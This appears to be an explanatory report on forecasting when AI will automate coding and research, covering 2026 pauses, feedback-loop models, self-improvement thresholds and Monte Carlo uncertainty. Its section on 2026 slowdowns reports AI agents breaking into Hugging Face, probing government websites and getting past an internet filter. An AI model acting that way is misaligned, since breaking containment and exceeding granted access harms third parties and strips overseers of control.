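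If a grade averages five measures, with four at 75% and salience (voters' interest in AI) at zero, the average is 60%, and at 60% the project's date is early 2028. Voters' lack of interest would have delayed the forecast by more than half a year, though it has no obvious effect on how fast a company can automate its coding. If anything, it probably speeds up automation, since uninterested voters are less likely to demand a slowdown. Interpreting the project's 70–90% range therefore requires knowing whether it includes salience.

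### What slowed AI down in 2026

Companies did pause some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press linked that pause to agents that had probed US government websites, while Press Trust of India attributed it to an agent that got past an internet filter.

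On either account, the pause followed an incident. Public opinion is a poor explanation for it, because opinion had hardly changed. Pew's figure for concern had risen from 50% to 52% in a year, within the margin of error, and Gallup's figure for technology was still at or below 1% after the Hugging Face break-in. Opinion may have mattered indirectly, since a company that fears a public backlash has more reason to stop after an accident. But a modeller trying to predict these pauses would have done better to estimate how often AI agents escape their restrictions than to follow the polls. Such incidents also complicate the forecast, because an agent that can break into another company is evidence of progress as well as a reason to pause.

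The August pause has little direct effect on a forecast. Even if it had stopped all progress at OpenAI, it would have delayed the company by only two weeks. By comparison, if the 80% time horizon doubles every seven months instead of every four, it takes 28 months longer to grow from its May 2026 value of 3.1 hours to a work-year of 2,000 hours. If a rival is close behind OpenAI, the pause may not delay the Automated Coder milestone at all, because the milestone is reached when any leading company has one.

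Government action would probably slow development more, since it can bind every company at once. AP reported that by October even the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for one in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. In September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors but does not limit the speed of development.

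State laws have not slowed AI much either. New York's law on the most advanced AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027, so it can explain a slowdown in 2026 only where companies prepared for it early. Pedersen notes that California and Colorado were going ahead with their own rules despite a December 2025 federal order that tried to override state laws, and that the European Union had postponed its rules for high-risk AI to 2027. When most of these decisions came, about half of Americans had been more concerned than excited about AI for at least two years.

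Concern may have had so little effect partly because voters had no party to express it through. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy. The midterm elections could change this, because Democrats won control of Congress in November and about three-quarters of Democrats say AI is developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. But EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the economy and living costs ranked well above AI among voters' concerns, so the new majority has no clear mandate to slow AI down.

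Public concern can affect AI development more directly through data centers. In a poll cited by EconoTimes, 72% of respondents opposed an AI data center in their own community. Opponents don't need a national law to block one, because local officials can often refuse permission to build. Construction was already one of the nearer-term limits on compute growth, so a modeller who wants to include public opposition could start with the number of projects that opponents delay or stop. Unlike the percentage of adults who are worried, that number corresponds to something physical in the model.

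### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has assumed no slowdown in its forecasts, which it considers more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. There is a good case for this, because people deciding whether to intervene need to know what would happen if they didn't. Also, without the assumption, a forecast that persuaded a government to slow AI down would turn out wrong as a result. The project's simulator can also estimate the effect of policies that limit the compute available for AI development.

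The cost is that the published date no longer answers the question most readers have, which is when the milestone will arrive. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 under the no-slowdown assumption. To turn this into an ordinary forecast, the reader needs one more number:

chance by 2030 = 60% × (1 − q)

Here q is the chance that a slowdown would push the Automated Coder past January 2030 in a world where it could otherwise have arrived by then. If q is 25%, the forecast falls to 45%, and if q is 50%, it falls to 30%. q should probably be higher than a reader's general estimate of the chance of a slowdown, because in worlds where an Automated Coder is feasible by 2030, AI is advancing fast, incidents like those of 2026 are more likely, and governments and companies have more reason to step in.

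The assumption also makes the forecast harder to test. If no Automated Coder exists in 2030, the forecasters could have been wrong about the technology, or a slowdown could have delayed it. Telling these apart requires a rule for what counts as a slowdown, and the 2026 pauses are hard to classify. A company that stops training because it can't contain its agents may be choosing caution, or it may have run into a technical problem that any developer would have to solve.

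Pauses can also affect a forecast's inputs. If a company trains less for two months, its next model scores lower than it would have, and a modeller who fits a trend to those scores will underestimate the pace of technical progress. A reader who then adds a delay for slowdowns counts part of the same pause twice.

Older forecasts are difficult to convert. Before August, the project's supplementary material implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns of this kind, but the project's members had thought little about them, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none.

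## Simulating how automation speeds up AI research

Causal simulations calculate the growth rate from a feedback loop, whereas trend extrapolations assume that the rate will hold or change in some fixed pattern. In the loop, better software lets AI do more of the research, which speeds up research and produces better software. But research also gets harder as researchers use up the easy discoveries. Progress can sustain itself only if the loop is stronger than this rising difficulty, though new chips and staff can keep progress going even when the loop is weaker.

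### Two equations

Kwa's model for METR shows the loop most plainly, because it has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model that he set out to simplify. His first equation gives the speed of software progress:

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is algorithmic efficiency, and S′ is how fast it is rising. L is human research labour, C is physical compute, and f is the automation fraction, the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents are constants. α sets how much extra labour helps, ζ sets how much extra compute helps, and β sets how quickly research gets harder as software improves.

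Dividing L by 1 − f applies the earlier speed-up formula, because people can concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do. Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks so quickly that nobody waits for it, and that extra work on one task cannot make up for too little on another.

His second equation gives the automation fraction:

f = σ(v × [ln(C × S) − ln E_hac])

C × S is effective compute, and E_hac is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of AI research tasks. The function σ is again an S-shaped curve, here running from 0 to 1. The constant v, which Kwa calls automation velocity, sets how quickly gains in effective compute turn into automated tasks. Raising f from 50% to 73% takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute, or about 12 times as much if 1/v is 2.5.

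Kwa chose this curve mainly because it is the simplest one that stays between 0 and 1. It also fits his intuition that, once AI does more than half the work, each further gain in capability automates a constant share of the remaining work. So f approaches 100% without reaching it.

Kwa sets the future paths of L and C in advance. A higher S raises f, which in turn makes S grow faster.

### One year by hand

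Dividing the first equation by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

S′ ÷ S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

Suppose α is 0.2, ζ is 0.7, β is 0.6 and 1/v is 2.5, all within the ranges Kwa considers plausible, and AI could do 35% of research tasks in January 2026. As Kwa assumes, software efficiency rises 5x over the year, compute rises 2.6x and the number of researchers doubles.

Effective compute then rises 13x (5 × 2.6). On the S-shaped curve, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks rises by 13^0.4, or 2.8x. It starts at 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or 0.54, and ends at 1.5, so f rises to 0.60. Each change multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency:

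| Input | Change over the year | Calculation | Growth rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Efficiency up 5x | 5^(−0.6) | 0.38 |
| Human labour | Doubled | 2^0.2 | 1.15 |
| Compute | Up 2.6x | 2.6^0.7 | 1.95 |
| Automation | f from 0.35 to 0.60 | (0.65 ÷ 0.40)^0.2 | 1.10 |

The product of the four multipliers is 0.94, so growth slows slightly, and software efficiency rises about 4.5x in the second year instead of 5x. AI's share of the research tasks has risen from about a third to three-fifths, but this has added only 10% to the growth rate. Efficiency would still have risen 4x in the second year without the added automation, but only 2.1x if automation had increased and compute had stayed flat.

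Repeating the step year by year gives a date. If compute growth falls to about 2x a year from 2029 and staff growth to 10%, f passes 99% in the autumn of 2031, roughly a year before Kwa's median. If automation never speeds up research, so that f still rises but has no effect on S, the date moves only to the spring of 2032. With these numbers, the feedback loop brings the milestone forward by about eight months, and growth in compute and staff accounts for most of the remaining progress.

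In the same run, research output grows roughly 750x by January 2035, within METR's reported range of 300x to 3,000x. Compute accounts for a factor of about 120, automation for 3.6 and extra staff for 1.7. Kwa also finds that compute growth affects research output more than labour growth does, even counting the labour that automation adds.

This division of credit depends heavily on α, and Kwa's view of α seems to have changed. In February his exponents gave labour between 12% and 35% of the combined weight of labour and compute. By July he was using Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which has an exponent of 0.55. If α is 0.55 and ζ is 0.35, the multipliers for the first year come to 1.02 instead of 0.94, and f passes 99% in early 2031, compared with early 2033 without feedback. This changes the forecast by only eight months, but the feedback loop now brings the date forward by two years. Because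 labour and compute are both growing fast, a poor estimate of α is good enough for forecasting the date, but not for predicting what a limit on chips would do.

Kwa's loop can't sustain itself in either case. If compute and staff stop growing, each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β) because research gets harder, and by at most 2^(αv) because more of it is automated. With the numbers in the table, those factors are 0.66 and 1.06, so growth slows. At the most favourable end of all Kwa's ranges, they are 0.81 and 1.18, and growth still slows. He intended this as part of a set of conservative assumptions. His model can therefore show how soon automation arrives if inputs keep growing, but not whether AI could accelerate its own progress without that growth.

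### Coding and research taste

Kwa treats research as a single kind of work, whereas the AI Futures Model separates it into two skills. Coding means setting up and running experiments. Research taste, as the AI Futures Project calls it, is the judgement needed to choose a direction, pick the experiments worth running and learn from the results.

A company has a limited number of chips, so once they are all in use, faster coding adds little. Better research taste still helps because it gets more out of each experiment. The modellers therefore expect improvements in taste to drive most of any further acceleration once AI has automated coding.

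They divide the path into three stages but use the same equations throughout. The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, which may use 5% of the company's compute. As in Kwa's model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. But this curve levels off at 105% by default, so AI reaches 100% at a definite point. Kwa finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary.

The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the company's best human. How long the stage lasts depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is at the start, and how fast it improves.

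In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers until it nears the limits of intelligence. It passes superintelligence on the way, which the project defines as being twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some runs reach superintelligence within months of the Superhuman AI Researcher. In others, the acceleration dies out first, and AI needs more compute to become superintelligent.

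### How far labour can replace compute

In Kwa's first equation, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. This follows from multiplying powers of the two together, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. The AI Futures Project instead uses a formula with an adjustable degree of substitution:

X = [w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

X is the rate at which a company gets through experiments, C is the compute available for them, L is coding labour, and w is the weight on compute. As ρ approaches zero, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is negative, each input limits how much the other can raise X. The next table shows how much X rises when coding labour grows and compute doesn't, with w set at 0.5 for illustration.

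| Coding labour multiplied by | ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | ρ = −0.15 | ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| Infinity | Infinity | 102 | 1.4 |

The project's median estimate for substitution between labour and compute is −0.15. It uses −2 for substitution between coding tasks, so when some tasks are automated, the rest soon become the constraint.

Lifland told Kwa that he had avoided Cobb-Douglas because it implies infinite progress if compute becomes infinite while labour stays the same. Kwa doesn't find that so implausible, because he thinks developers with infinite compute would reach superintelligence within weeks and then find algorithms that would otherwise take humans billions of years. He also argues that the choice makes little practical difference, since the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he simulates.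 In the table, the two assumptions give nearly the same result for a tenfold change. For a hundredfold change they differ by about 1.5x, which is too little to matter much to the date of an Automated Coder. The choice matters more after that date, when the number of AI workers could grow by much larger factors.

Nobody has a good measurement of ρ for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an inconclusive attempt to infer it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. The paper suggests that AI companies measure it by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

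### A singularity of taste alone

The AI Futures Project has its own test for a self-sustaining loop, which assumes that AI does all the research and that compute and coding no longer improve. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^m through better taste and by 2^(−β) through rising difficulty. If m is greater than β, growth accelerates, which the project calls a taste-only singularity.

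The same two numbers show how strong the acceleration is. Each doubling of AI's uplift to research takes b times as long as the one before, where

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The project's median values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so b is about 1.2. Each doubling therefore takes about 20% longer than the last, and the loop by itself dies down. But the values are uncertain, and b falls below 1 in 38% of simulations. In the older model behind *AI 2027*, b was about 0.7.

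The AI Futures Project finds self-sustaining growth in more than a third of its runs, while Kwa rules it out across all his ranges. The difference comes mostly from m, which has no counterpart in Kwa's equations. Because there was no record for taste itself, the project estimated how fast it improves from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he didn't trust the model much for the arrival of the Automated Coder, and trusted it even less for this stage.

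Some direct evidence has since come from Anthropic, which compared its models with human researchers at making decisions about AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. That is a real improvement in something close to taste, but m depends on how much more valuable the better decisions were, which a win rate doesn't measure.

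### Putting the economy in the loop

The AI Futures Model and GATE both build on Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it has three production functions, for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute, and the output of one time step determines how much capital, compute and automation there is in the next. Davidson took the amount of training needed for full automation from Cotra's earlier comparisons with the human brain. Over many runs, the median date for AI that could do all cognitive work was 2045, and the median time to get there from AI that could do 20% of it was 3.6 years.

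The AI Futures Project kept the part about software research and left out automated chip-making and the wider economy, while Epoch AI kept the economy in its model, GATE. In GATE, investment buys chips and pays for research into better hardware and software, which together increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks and lets companies run more "digital workers" on the tasks AI can already do. Both increase output, and part of the extra output is invested back into AI.

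In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), an imaginary "social planner" divides the world's output between consumption and investment to maximize the value of consumption over time. By default, this planner knows in advance how automation will turn out.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the model's default settings give world economic growth of 23% in 2027, and that the best level of investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Actual investment is still approaching $1 trillion a year. The model's planner invests so much because the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year, so getting AI that could do all their work even slightly sooner would be worth a great deal.

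Growth in GATE exceeds 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Many economists would expect the other 70% to hold the economy back, an argument they call the Baumol effect. GATE includes this effect, with a ρ of −0.65 between tasks. The formula for substitution shows why it is weak. If AI did 30% of tasks at no cost and people moved to the rest, the combined input of labour would rise by

(1 − 0.3)^(1/ρ − 1) = 0.7^(−2.54) ≈ 2.5

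Under Kwa's assumption that no task can replace another, it would rise only 1.4x. An economy with room to more than double its labour input can grow very fast for a few years before the remaining tasks stop that growth.

Potlogea and Ho call growth of 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, attributes some of the model's unrealistic results to the assumption that software alone can replace people at every task, including those that would need robots. The developers added three optional settings that slow growth. One makes investors ignore most of the benefits their research brings others, another makes them unsure how far automation can go, and the third stops displaced workers from moving to new tasks. With all three in use, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. The first two together only reduce initial investment from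 24% of world output to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho say they can't explain exactly why the model and the world differ so much. They stopped adding such settings partly to avoid forcing the model to give a result they had chosen.

The outside reviewers disagreed about the direction of GATE's errors. In comments published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised it as a benchmark for other economists but objected to the fixed ρ. He argued that AI that assists experienced staff today may supervise or replace them later, so how much people and AI complement each other should change during the simulation. He also wanted the model to include new tasks that appear as old ones disappear, and taxes or subsidies that push investment away from the planner's choice. Golub doubted that the world invests too little in AI research, since companies ignore the harm it may do as well as the benefits.

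Greenblatt thought GATE was far too slow. In his view, it makes "fatal assumptions" that amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people, and it doesn't separate the compute that companies use for research experiments from other compute. Even the scenario presented as its 95th percentile was less aggressive than his own median. He had spent about three hours on the paper and skimmed some of it, so he may have missed settings that address his objections. But Potlogea and Ho confirm his main point, that a rapid acceleration inside AI companies alone is practically impossible in GATE. Software efficiency can improve by several factors of ten in a year only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000% that year.

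The hosts of Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, said they nearly fell off their chairs at the 23% figure. Even readers who share that reaction can learn from GATE that if a planner with good foresight would spend twenty-five times what the world does, the speed of this loop depends mainly on what investors believe and can finance. GATE's dates assume that neither beliefs nor financing holds investment back.

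### Is the loop strong enough?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, point out that this doesn't follow. AI could do all the research and still progress more and more slowly if discoveries became harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them. They ask instead whether progress would accelerate if human labour, compute and every other outside input stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

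r × u × k > 1

Here r is the return to research, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The letter k stands for how much AI's capability rises when software becomes more efficient, and u for how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. (The paper writes these as elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity for a 1% change in another.)

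The economists set r to 1 because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so k is 6.5. Self-sustaining acceleration then requires u to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

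The evidence for u is thin. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported an uplift of 4x, which works out to 9% a point, well short of 15%. The economists think even 4x is probably too high, and note that research output rises by less than workers' uplift. Greenblatt's rule reduces the 4x to 2.1x, or about 5% a point.

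The threshold is less certain than this suggests, because it depends on r. The paper lists estimates of software efficiency growth from 1.5x a year, for small training runs, to 10x, and the calculation uses 3x. At 2.5x, one estimate for the largest runs, the threshold rises to about 18%. At 10x, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% from the staff survey, which would reverse the conclusion. But if k is right, efficiency growth of 10x a year would by itself raise the index by 15 points a year. The best scores have been rising about that fast, so more compute would have added nothing. That would be strange, though less so than it once was, because the best models in the years after GPT-4 used little more compute than GPT-4 did.

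An average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues believe that u has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Later reports from Anthropic offer a rough check. Its staff said that their productivity doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model a few months later. To meet the 15% threshold, that doubling would have to come from a gain of at most five points. At METR's estimate of 29 points a year, Anthropic gains five points in about two months. The staff's figures therefore suggest that the loop is somewhat below the threshold, unless the gap between the models was very short. Accounting for labour's limited share in research lowers the estimate further.

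METR found that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast by October, but this doesn't show whether the acceleration was self-sustaining, because Anthropic was adding compute throughout. Self-sustaining acceleration would continue even if Anthropic stopped adding compute. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two co-authors call the paper's calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

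Those who expect stronger feedback mostly assume more automation than exists today. If AI did all the research, doubling software efficiency would let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If that also doubled research effort, r alone would determine whether progress accelerated, and any value above 1 would be enough. The economists' value of 1 is exactly at that threshold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that the true value is probably higher, because AI software has improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown.

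That comparison leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Human researchers gained compute as their numbers grew, so some of the progress that Forethought credits to them may have come from the added compute. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling the number of researchers without adding compute would raise research effort by less than 50%, and r would have to exceed 1.8. Any improvement in the AI researchers' taste would lower that requirement again, which is why the AI Futures Project puts so much effort into estimating taste.

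Research in other fields and economic growth could make up for a weak software loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between fields of research with feedback from higher output to research budgets. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Cunningham and colleagues include similar economic loops in their equations but leave them out of the 15% calculation, partly because they expect those loops to be slower. Their threshold therefore tests whether AI can accelerate on software alone, and failing that test wouldn't rule out a slower acceleration through revenue and chips.

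An acceleration can also begin and then stop. Suppose that building a model takes two processes, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. Once that process costs almost nothing, nearly all the remaining cost comes from the other, and further savings on the first hardly lower the total. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If the code that runs on a chip already achieves 50% of the possible speed, its speed can at most double. AI may improve fastest at work a computer can check, such as optimizing code, and more slowly at the broader skills that most of the economy pays for. AI companies could then see rapid progress in their own research while the rest of the economy changes little.

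Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects this sort of friction to keep progress over the next few years closer to linear than exponential. It accepts that models will become central to their own development, but argues that adding more agents and compute to a problem produces more and more repetition and waste.

Most of these models may also predict progress that is too fast, because they multiply software efficiency by compute, which assumes that a better algorithm helps by the same factor at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic gains were larger for bigger training runs. In an extreme version, the available compute caps the benefit of better algorithms, so AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would reach a limit however clever they were. Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt this. Developers may have found algorithms suited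 to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing, and might have found others if it hadn't.

Companies could narrow the disagreement by publishing how much of their research budget they spend on running AI. Outsiders need that figure to estimate both r and u. OpenAI came closest in July 2026, when it reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must therefore have started at 1% or less, but outsiders don't know how large it is now.

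## Sampling uncertain parameters, and what the sample leaves out

The hand calculation with Kwa's equations, which reached 99% automation in the autumn of 2031, used one value for each parameter, though Kwa considers a range of values plausible for most of them. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value at random from each range, runs the model and records the date of the milestone, then repeats this thousands of times. If the milestone arrives by the end of 2032 in 5,200 of 10,000 runs, the model gives it a 52% chance of arriving by then.

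Kokotajlo's three-number model is small enough to show this by hand. Suppose that coding uplift in August 2026 was 1.4, 2 or 4, that uplift minus one doubles every 3.5, 5 or 7 months, and that all nine combinations are equally likely. If an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 20, the months to go are:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling in 3.5 months | Doubling in 5 months | Doubling in 7 months |
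|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 21.2 | 29.7 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 13.3 | 18.6 |

Seven of the nine combinations produce an Automated Coder by the end of 2028, so the chance in this tiny simulation is 78%. The median wait is 19.5 months, which puts the arrival in the spring of 2028.

More runs make the estimate more precise, but they can't correct a badly chosen parameter range. With 40 runs, the number in Kwa's graphs, an estimate of a 50% chance will typically be off by about 8 percentage points, and with 10,000 runs by about half a point.

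### Where the ranges come from

In his note for METR, Kwa calls his assumptions "basically educated guesses". Some other ranges are better supported. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates how much faster software would improve once AI could do AI research by itself. It draws on surveys of AI researchers, a list of specific gains and a simple economic calculation, but its range is still sixteenfold.

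| Parameter | Range or median | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty exponent, β (Kwa) | 0.3 to 1 | Educated guess |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v (Kwa) | 1.5 to 4.2 | Educated guess; his colleague David Rein would start at 2.1 |
| Automation fraction in January 2026, f (Kwa) | 0.25 to 0.5 | Educated guess |
| Doubling time of uplift minus one (Kokotajlo) | Median of 5 months | Staff surveys, adjusted by judgement |
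| First speed-up from automated AI research (Forethought) | 2x to 32x, median 8x | Surveys, a list of gains and a calculation |

Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time combines survey data with judgement. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which is a doubling time of about two months for uplift minus one. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose subjective sense was that uplift was growing more slowly. The surveys were also shaky evidence, because the first covered only heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and reported a median, while the second reported a geometric mean.

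The ends of a range matter as much as its middle. Kwa draws from triangular distributions, which favour values near a peak and exclude values beyond the ends. His February ranges for the exponent on labour stopped at 0.35, so none of the February runs could have included the 0.55 he was using by July.

Some inputs have a single value instead of a range. In all of Kwa's runs, compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029. Replacing that with 5x a year, the growth rate of the largest training runs, moves the hand calculation from autumn 2031 to mid-2029. There are good reasons to prefer the lower figure, but a reader who sees only the spread of Kwa's dates would not know that it leaves out this uncertainty. The forecast published with *AI 2027* had a more serious version of the same problem. It sampled the length of the first doubling of the time horizon, but originally made each later doubling exactly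 10% shorter than the one before in every superexponential run.

### Which parameters move the date

That 10% is one value of the AI Futures Model's doubling difficulty growth factor. A factor of 1 makes each doubling of the time horizon as hard as the last, and a lower factor makes each one easier than the last. According to Kwa's note for METR, changing this factor alone can move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the factor, which is one of his main reasons for leaving time horizons out of his own model.

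The size of the effect depends on the other settings. With Kokotajlo's settings, switching from superexponential to exponential growth delayed the date by only five years. The required horizon accounts for much of the difference, because a longer horizon takes more doublings, and making each doubling faster than the last then saves more time. In the earlier example, where the first doubling took four months, this saved six months in reaching a horizon of 250 hours and 22 months in reaching 20,000 hours.

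Kwa tested his own model by fixing one parameter at a time, sampling the rest, and recording the median date. The difficulty exponent and the speed of automation mattered most. Even with β at 0.9, the median was 2034, and it reached 2036 only if 1/v exceeded 3.6, which means that software must become about 37 times as efficient to raise automation from 50% to 73%. The other parameters had modest effects. The hand calculation gives a similar picture:

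| Setting changed | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|
| None (β = 0.6, 1/v = 2.5, f = 0.35) | Autumn 2031 |
| f = 0.25 | Mid-2032 |
| f = 0.5 | Late 2030 |
| β = 0.3 | Mid-2029 |
| β = 1 | Early 2034 |
| 1/v = 1.5 | End of 2028 |
| 1/v = 4.2 | Autumn 2037 |
| β = 1 and 1/v = 4.2 | 2042 |

Raising β to 1 delays the date by a little over two years, and raising 1/v to 4.2 delays it by six. Raising both delays it by almost eleven, because slower automation requires more software progress and a high β makes each further step harder. A test that changes one parameter and holds the rest at their middle values would miss the extra delay from raising both. Kwa's test is better because it samples the rest, but it still reports a median, which tells us little about the extremes.

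### Parameters that move together

Sampling each parameter separately also assumes that knowing the value of one would not help the modeller estimate another. The nine-run example shows what can go wrong. A one-at-a-time test of it uses only the middle row and middle column of the table, and finds that changing the starting uplift moves the wait between 13 and 28 months, while changing the doubling time moves it between 15 and 30.

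Now suppose uplift and growth are linked, so that only three of the nine combinations can occur. If high uplift always goes with fast growth, the waits are 9, 21 and 39 months. If high uplift always goes with slow growth, the waits are about 19, 19 and 21 months, and nearly all the uncertainty disappears. The one-at-a-time test gives the same result in both cases.

For uplift, the first kind of link is more likely. If Anthropic's staff always exaggerated their gains by the same proportion, the starting value would be too high but the doubling time would be right. If they exaggerated more as they grew more enthusiastic, both numbers would be too optimistic, and correcting one would require correcting the other. The true range of dates would then be wider than the range from independent draws.

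Kwa samples his basic assumptions independently, so some combinations are hard to believe. In one possible run, AI can do half of research tasks in January 2026 and 1/v is 4.2. If effective compute grew 13x during 2025, as he assumes for 2026, the same curve would give AI 35% of the tasks in January 2025, enough to speed researchers up by about 50%. But in that month, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Such runs reach 99% automation around 2035, so rejecting them would make the median somewhat earlier.

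The AI Futures Project links some of its model's parameters, assuming for instance that if AI's coding improves quickly, its research taste probably does too. As a result, runs with early dates tend to have a fast acceleration afterwards. The feedback from research taste is at least as strong as in the older *AI 2027* model in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is right. He reasons that if coding takes longer to automate, companies will have accumulated far more compute by then, and the acceleration could be extremely fast.

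### Doubt about the equations

All these problems concern the numbers. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the equations, and a Monte Carlo simulation includes it only if the modeller supplies more than one set. Suppose one structure gives an 80% chance of the milestone by 2032 and another gives 20%. If w is the weight on the first, the combined forecast is

chance by 2032 = w × 80% + (1 − w) × 20%

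With equal weights, the answer is 50%. If the forecaster rereads the arguments and raises w from 0.5 to 0.8, it becomes 68% without any new measurements. More runs of either model would not show which weight is right.

The gap between structures can be this large in practice. With Lifland's estimates, the time-horizon model behind *AI 2027* and its successor differed by about five years in their median date for a superhuman coder. By the date to which the old model gave a 50% chance, the AI Futures Project found that the new one gave only 9%. It divided the five years as follows:

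| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before full coding automation | About 2 years |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Compute for experiments added to the equations | About 1 year |

New parameter values account for about two of the five years. Most of the rest came from changes in how the equations connected those values, which sampling within the old model could not have revealed.

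The model also becomes more likely to diverge from reality the further ahead it runs, as the project acknowledges. As a rule of thumb, the project expects a trend to last about as long as it already has. METR's record of time horizons begins with a model from 2019, so by this rule it supports a forecast into the early 2030s, but the simulations run into the 2050s and beyond. The late dates in the sample therefore have the least support, though dropping them would make the forecast look far too certain.

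In August 2026 the project brought one structural question into the calculation, namely how capable an Automated Coder must be. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that their reliance on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now combine estimates from time horizons, uplift and revenue. Each forecaster chooses the weights, and uplift gets the most weight. This works like the formula with w, but only for that one question. The rest of the model is the same in all three versions.

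One of the modellers at the AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of measurements should reduce the uncertainty on average, but could easily increase it. If progress looks slower than expected, more of the probability moves to later decades, when compute and staff grow more slowly, so the same uncertainty about capability covers more years.

### How forecasters correct their own output

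Because the sample leaves things out, the forecasters adjust its results by hand. With Lifland's settings, the model gave late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but his own median in December 2025 was mid-2032. He chose a later date mainly to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes. The previous model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder when his own median was 2030, and he had come to think 2030 was closer to the truth. He wanted a smaller correction this time because his team had tested the new model more thoroughly.

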